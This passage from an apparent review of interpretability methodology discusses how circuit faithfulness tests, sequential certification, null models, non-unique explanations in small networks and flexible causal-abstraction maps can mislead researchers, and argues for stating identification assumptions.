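Shi and colleagues count the documentation circuit as minimal in their main results, but they report in their appendix that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. This makes it easier to pass with a small sample. For example, a circuit that beats the model on 3 of 10 inputs passes the equivalence test (p = 0.44), but one that beats it on 30 of 100, the same proportion, fails (p ≈ 0.025). Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass.

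The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences. A circuit fails if it is slightly worse than the model on every sentence, but passes if it is far better on half of the sentences and far worse on the other half.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is an easier test. The two GPT-2 small circuits reproduced the model's behavior significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. They are also larger than necessary, since removing about half of the connections in the circuit for years, or about a fifth of those in the circuit for indirect objects, would not make the circuit less faithful.

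### Looking at the results along the way

Standard tests assume that the researcher fixes the number of inputs beforehand. In practice, researchers look at the results after a few hundred runs, then stop, continue, or add interventions where the explanation seems weak. Checking the results repeatedly creates another multiple-comparisons problem. When there is no real effect, someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 19% of the time.

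*Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers a way to do all this without losing control of the error rate. In this method, Asiaee (2026) first has the researcher declare which inputs and interventions the claim covers and a score between 0 and 1 for each run, such as the share of the logit difference that a patch recovers. The quantity to estimate is the average score over everything the claim covers. If the number of runs n is fixed, the average in the sample lies within

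√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, this margin is 0.043. To allow for a look after every run, Asiaee replaces δ with a smaller amount for each n:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These amounts add up to δ over all n, so the chance that the true average ever falls outside the range is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks. This widens the margin after 1,000 runs to 0.095.

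A second method gives much narrower ranges when the scores vary little. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets on each run that the true average is not a particular value, such as 0.90. If the true average is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching £20. If the gambler does reach £20, the researcher can reject 0.90, no matter how many times they have checked the results. The range contains every value the researcher has not yet rejected in this way.

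Adding interventions where failures seem likely would bias a simple average. Suppose that an explanation scores 1 on 90% of the interventions a claim covers, the easy ones, and 0 on the other 10%, the difficult ones. The true average is 0.9, but a researcher who uses half of the runs for difficult interventions gets 0.5. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each run by its probability under the original sampling plan divided by its probability under the new one. The easy runs get a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the difficult ones 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0, which is 0.9. The method requires a known probability for every intervention, so it can't include a counterexample that someone simply thought of.

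Asiaee tried the betting method on circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For a 13-head circuit, it confirmed an average recovery of at least 90% after 102 runs, while the simpler method needed 1,875. But three heads alone recovered 96.4%, compared with 97.2% for all 13, so a certified score is not evidence that a circuit is complete. The scores also cap recovery at 100%, so they don't show the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found.

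The result also depends on how the researcher sets up the test. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee tested a simplified version that kept half of one layer's units. It agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to the swap probability used. Asiaee notes that the method can't be used to determine whether the chosen score captures the mechanism.

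### New prompts and predictions made in advance

A researcher who picks the highest-scoring component and reports its score on the same data will overstate its effect. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 attention heads. If none of them had any effect and each measurement had a random error of about 0.1, the best head would still seem to have an effect of about 0.26. Its average effect on new prompts would be zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) guards against this by scoring each description again on ten new samples of text. It counts a weight as interpretable only if the weight's average score on those samples is high and clearly above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

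Testing on new prompts helps rule out luck and selection, but it doesn't fix a mistaken comparison. For example, the probe on the BERT with random weights passed a test on new sentences because they contained the same words as the sentences used to train the probe.

Researchers can also select a favorable result by choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Miller and colleagues found six choices that change a circuit's faithfulness score. Even with only two options for each, there are 64 versions of the test, and someone who tries several and reports the best has made multiple comparisons that readers can't see. Psychologists responded to a similar problem with preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. Méloux and colleagues suggest it for interpretability too. To preregister a claim about a neuron, researchers would specify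 the prompts, the value to set the neuron to when ablating it, the measure, and the smallest effect that counts as success.

Preregistration is harder to enforce here than in a drug trial, because anyone with a copy of the model can run the experiment privately before registering it. Predictions about an unreleased model, or about prompts that a rival team will write, would be more convincing. Preregistration also suits only the last stage of a project. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses worth testing.

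### Choosing a rival that is hard to beat

Each null model removes something different, so a result that beats one may not beat another:

| Comparison | What it removes | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between texts and labels | The activations carry information about the label |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the model learned | Training contributed to the result |
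| Trained word vectors, random layers | What the layers learned | The layers add something to the word vectors |
| Partly trained model | What the model learned later | The result depends on later training |
| Random rotation of the activations | The original axes | The axes matter |
| Partly random autoencoder | Part of the autoencoder's training | Training the autoencoder further helped |
| Random circuits of the same size | The choice of components | These components matter more than most |

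The main objection to comparing a trained network with random ones is that the test is too easy to pass. Méloux and colleagues agree, and call the removal of dead salmons "a very low bar". Almost any effect of training will distinguish a trained network from a random one, including effects unrelated to the claim. If a researcher labels a feature "deception" when it actually responds to formal English, the feature could still pass the test against every random network.

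Comparing a trained network with a random one measures how much training added, so it can also be too strict a test if the claim is only that information is present. Most layers of BERT did no better than random networks at predicting parts of speech, because the words themselves reveal so much about their parts of speech and random layers pass this information on. BERT's layers still contain the information, and later layers may use it.

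A network with random weights is a very weak null model for claims about mechanism. It can't pick the right indirect object, for example, so it has no behaviour for a circuit to explain. A stronger null model would do the task well by a different, known algorithm. Researchers can already compile small transformers from programs, so they could build one without the claimed mechanism and check whether a method still reports it. No such null model exists for most of what a large model does, so in those cases researchers should compare the claimed mechanism with other explanations of the same trained network.

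## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

Comparing a mechanism with its rivals helps only if some experiment can distinguish them. If an explanation passes its causal tests and beats every null model, but an incompatible explanation would pass the same tests, we can't determine from the results which one is right. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out either number, however precisely they measure the sum. They need a different measurement, such as the difference between the two.

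### Two circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues give a small example in their paper on dead salmons. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B. It outputs 1 if either component is 1, so the output always equals X. To test the circuit that contains only A, we hold B at 0. The output still equals X, so this circuit is perfectly faithful. By the same test, so is the circuit that contains only B.

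| Experiment | Full network | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, but A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, but B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Changing one component at a time is enough to decide between the circuits, but no amount of data from the first two experiments could do so. Preferring the smallest circuit would rule out the only one that passes all four tests and leave the other two tied.

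### An exhaustive search in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many explanations fit small neural networks. The networks were small enough for the researchers to try a huge number of candidates. They called two explanations incompatible if they proposed different algorithms for the same behaviour, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

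One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 536 such sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that could carry its variables. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

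Their detailed results for another XOR network help explain these numbers. In one of its circuits, both neurons in the first layer have their highest activation when both inputs are 0, a middling one when one input is 1, and their lowest when both are 1. To read such a neuron as a logic gate, one has to choose a cut-off:

- With a low cut-off, the neuron is "on" unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate.
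- With a high cut-off, it is "on" only if both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate.

Exactly one input is 1 when NAND is on and NOR is off, so the algorithm needs one gate of each kind. But either neuron can be interpreted as the NAND gate, with the other as NOR. A neuron in the next layer can then be labelled either "NAND or NOR" or just "NAND", because NOR is never on when NAND is off. Choices like these give this circuit 24 interpretations.

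Some of this variety comes from requiring explanations to use logic gates. Describing both first-layer neurons as tracking how many inputs are 1 would be more accurate, and would remove the need to decide which of them is NAND. Many of the 85 circuits may also be overlapping parts of one redundant mechanism, like A and B. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because they passed every swap. But XOR has only four possible inputs, which make 16 ordered pairs, and each swap can only produce a 0 or a 1, so a wrong alignment is much more likely to pass than it would be in the network that adds three digits.

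Larger networks allow more tests but also more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions, presumably because less of the network was free to support alternative explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

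Language models differ from these networks in size, architecture and training, so researchers have also looked for alternative circuits in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it strong non-uniqueness when two circuits both stay within a small margin of the model's accuracy but share few connections. It measures overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, so two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 11%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits carry out the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer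 and less common when it had high confidence. The problem therefore extends beyond toy networks, but its severity depends on the behaviour under study.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

An algorithm can match a network only under some map between its variables and the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be as complicated as one likes, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

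- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer retains all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
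- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. The theorem applies only when the network and the algorithm give the same answers, so it doesn't match a network that adds with an algorithm that multiplies. But it does cover different ways of reaching the same answer, and an explanation is supposed to tell these apart.

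The network that adds three digits shows how this is possible. Suppose it first calculates x + y, but someone claims that it first calculates y + z. For the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 7, 9), the claim predicts an output of 1 + 16, or 17. Each input produces different activations, so the map can recover the digits from them, calculate y + z itself, and put the sum in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map returns activations that the later layers turn into 17, so the test succeeds even though the network never calculated y + z.

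A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of items, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map. With the most complex map, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights, on a task with two possible answers.

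The researchers also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights on identifying indirect objects. The algorithm had one variable, for whether the repeated name was the first or the second. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size while their weights were still random. An untrained model can't identify indirect objects, so the map must have supplied most of the solution. A map's accuracy was low on names it hadn't been trained on. The researchers also failed to find a map for one algorithm on the comparison task, probably because their maps were still too simple. A claim can therefore fail in practice despite the theorem, but a high score from a flexible map is weak evidence for it.

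### Why linear maps don't settle it

The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations, as distributed alignment search does. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. This is some evidence that the maps were finding something the model had learned.

But this remedy assumes that the model stores its variables along directions, which is itself in dispute. If a rotation fails, the algorithm may be wrong, or the variable may be stored nonlinearly, as *MIB* suggests for the carried 1 in addition. Nonlinear maps would cover the second possibility but would also bring back the false matches. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards the linear hypothesis in the Pythia case, but say they can't formally justify that preference.

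Linear maps can also find false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a test of whether the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. In English it doesn't, since "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" both take "is". Suppose a model's activations have one coordinate for gender, −1 for the man and +1 for the woman, and another for the verb, where a negative value gives "is" and a positive one "are". The man's state is (−1, −0.5) and the woman's is (1, −0.5). Patching the direction halfway between the two axes from the woman's sentence into the man's adds (1, 1) to his state, giving (0, 0.5). The verb coordinate is now positive, so the model writes "are", and the test wrongly suggests that gender controls the verb.

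This resembles the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, except that the model normally uses the verb coordinate, so it isn't dormant. In a real model, the gender direction will often have a use too, such as helping to choose between "he" and "she", so researchers can't rely on finding a disconnected part to remove. Sutter and colleagues found such false features in pretrained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

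### Ways of responding

One response is to accept every explanation that passes the tests. Méloux and colleagues note that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Explanations at different levels of detail can also be true at the same time. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation as an abstraction of a circuit and notes that every circuit is then an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

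Accepting several explanations is harmless only if they agree in every situation that matters to the user. The labels "NAND" and "NAND or NOR" disagree if someone patches the first-layer neurons so that NAND is off and NOR is on. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise reports that circuits found through different defensible analyses of a behaviour were not functionally interchangeable. Given the theorem, someone who allows any map would have to accept every algorithm that solves the task, and so would learn no more about the network than its outputs already show.

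Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), accept that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that loose definitions of computation make it trivial to say that a physical system runs a program. But they deny that all the algorithms explain the network equally well. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases. If a model compares a price with two bounds, that explanation should still work when the price is in Turkish lira. This standard counts against the nonlinear maps that failed on new names. It can't help much with XOR, which has no new cases beyond its four inputs. A wrong direction can also sometimes generalise, as the one in GPT-2 small's MLP did.

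Preferring the simplest explanation helps more against the theorem than against the exhaustive search. A map that works like a lookup table is far more complex than a rotation, and counting that complexity against the explanation would rule out many false matches. But it is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. Researchers who used probes argued over this years earlier and never settled it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend simplicity as evidence of truth, but Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation in the small networks. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

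More varied interventions are the best response to the example with A and B, and could also distinguish the two labels for the later XOR neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give causal grounds for leaving out any component. But different interventions can disagree completely about the same neurons, as zero ablation and resampling did in one of the studies in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. And more swaps of the same kind can't rule out the map that the theorem guarantees, because that map passes all of them, including swaps of several variables at once. The new tests would have to include inputs the map wasn't built for, or changes to the network that don't go through the map.

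Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's behaviour has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures the network has learned. They call this the ur-explanation. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't roughly true. They argue that, similarly, a network that predicts new data well must contain structures that correspond to the world. And if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations layer by layer, it would be a miracle if the explanation didn't roughly match the network's own.

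This is a reason to believe that good explanations describe something real, but it doesn't show that only one can succeed. In the XOR circuit, each set of labels is consistent with the activations of every neuron, so matching the network's steps doesn't decide between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that an explanation should predict the exact activations, not just which side of a cut-off they fall on. That would exclude many labels, but taken to its limit it favours a full record of the network's calculations, which they regard as too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation. They could also reply that their argument is about networks that generalise, which a network with four possible inputs hardly does. The theorem is a more serious problem, because a flexible map can make any algorithm's steps match the network's. Their argument therefore needs an independent reason to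 prefer some maps to others.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Since tests alone don't single out an explanation, the conclusion also depends on assumptions about the network. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state them, as economists do when they claim that one thing causes another. They list the main ones for four methods:

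| Method | What a causal claim assumes |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal route; the patch doesn't open a dormant one; the measure captures the behaviour of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | The directions are the model's own; features can't be split further; each has one meaning; none that matter are missing |
| Causal abstraction | The match between algorithm and network holds under intervention; the search finds real matches rather than artefacts |
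| Probing with ablation | The concept is stored in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour is due to the concept |

Later work has challenged several of these claims. Makelov and colleagues found patches that activate dormant pathways, Leask and colleagues found features that split into smaller ones, and both papers by Sutter and colleagues describe matches that are artefacts of the search.

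Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including the ones on the indirect-object circuit, Alpaca and *Towards Monosemanticity*. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what else had to be true, and another three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of methods, kept scores and assumptions separate. In a second audit of 30 papers, Lin and Liu again report no sections on identification assumptions. They count 19 to 26 papers that used a score in place of the assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

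The audits are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Two people coded the 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had a section on assumptions. They agreed on how well papers disclosed assumptions only 57% of the time, which scores 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also makes mistakes about the work it audits. For example, it says the features in *Towards Monosemanticity* came from GPT-2, but they came from a one-layer model.

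The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want a paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. They accept that these statements of assumptions could become boilerplate. For the indirect-object circuit, one assumption would be that the 26 heads include every route by which the model picks the right name. The circuit failed Wang and colleagues' own completeness test, which is evidence against this assumption.
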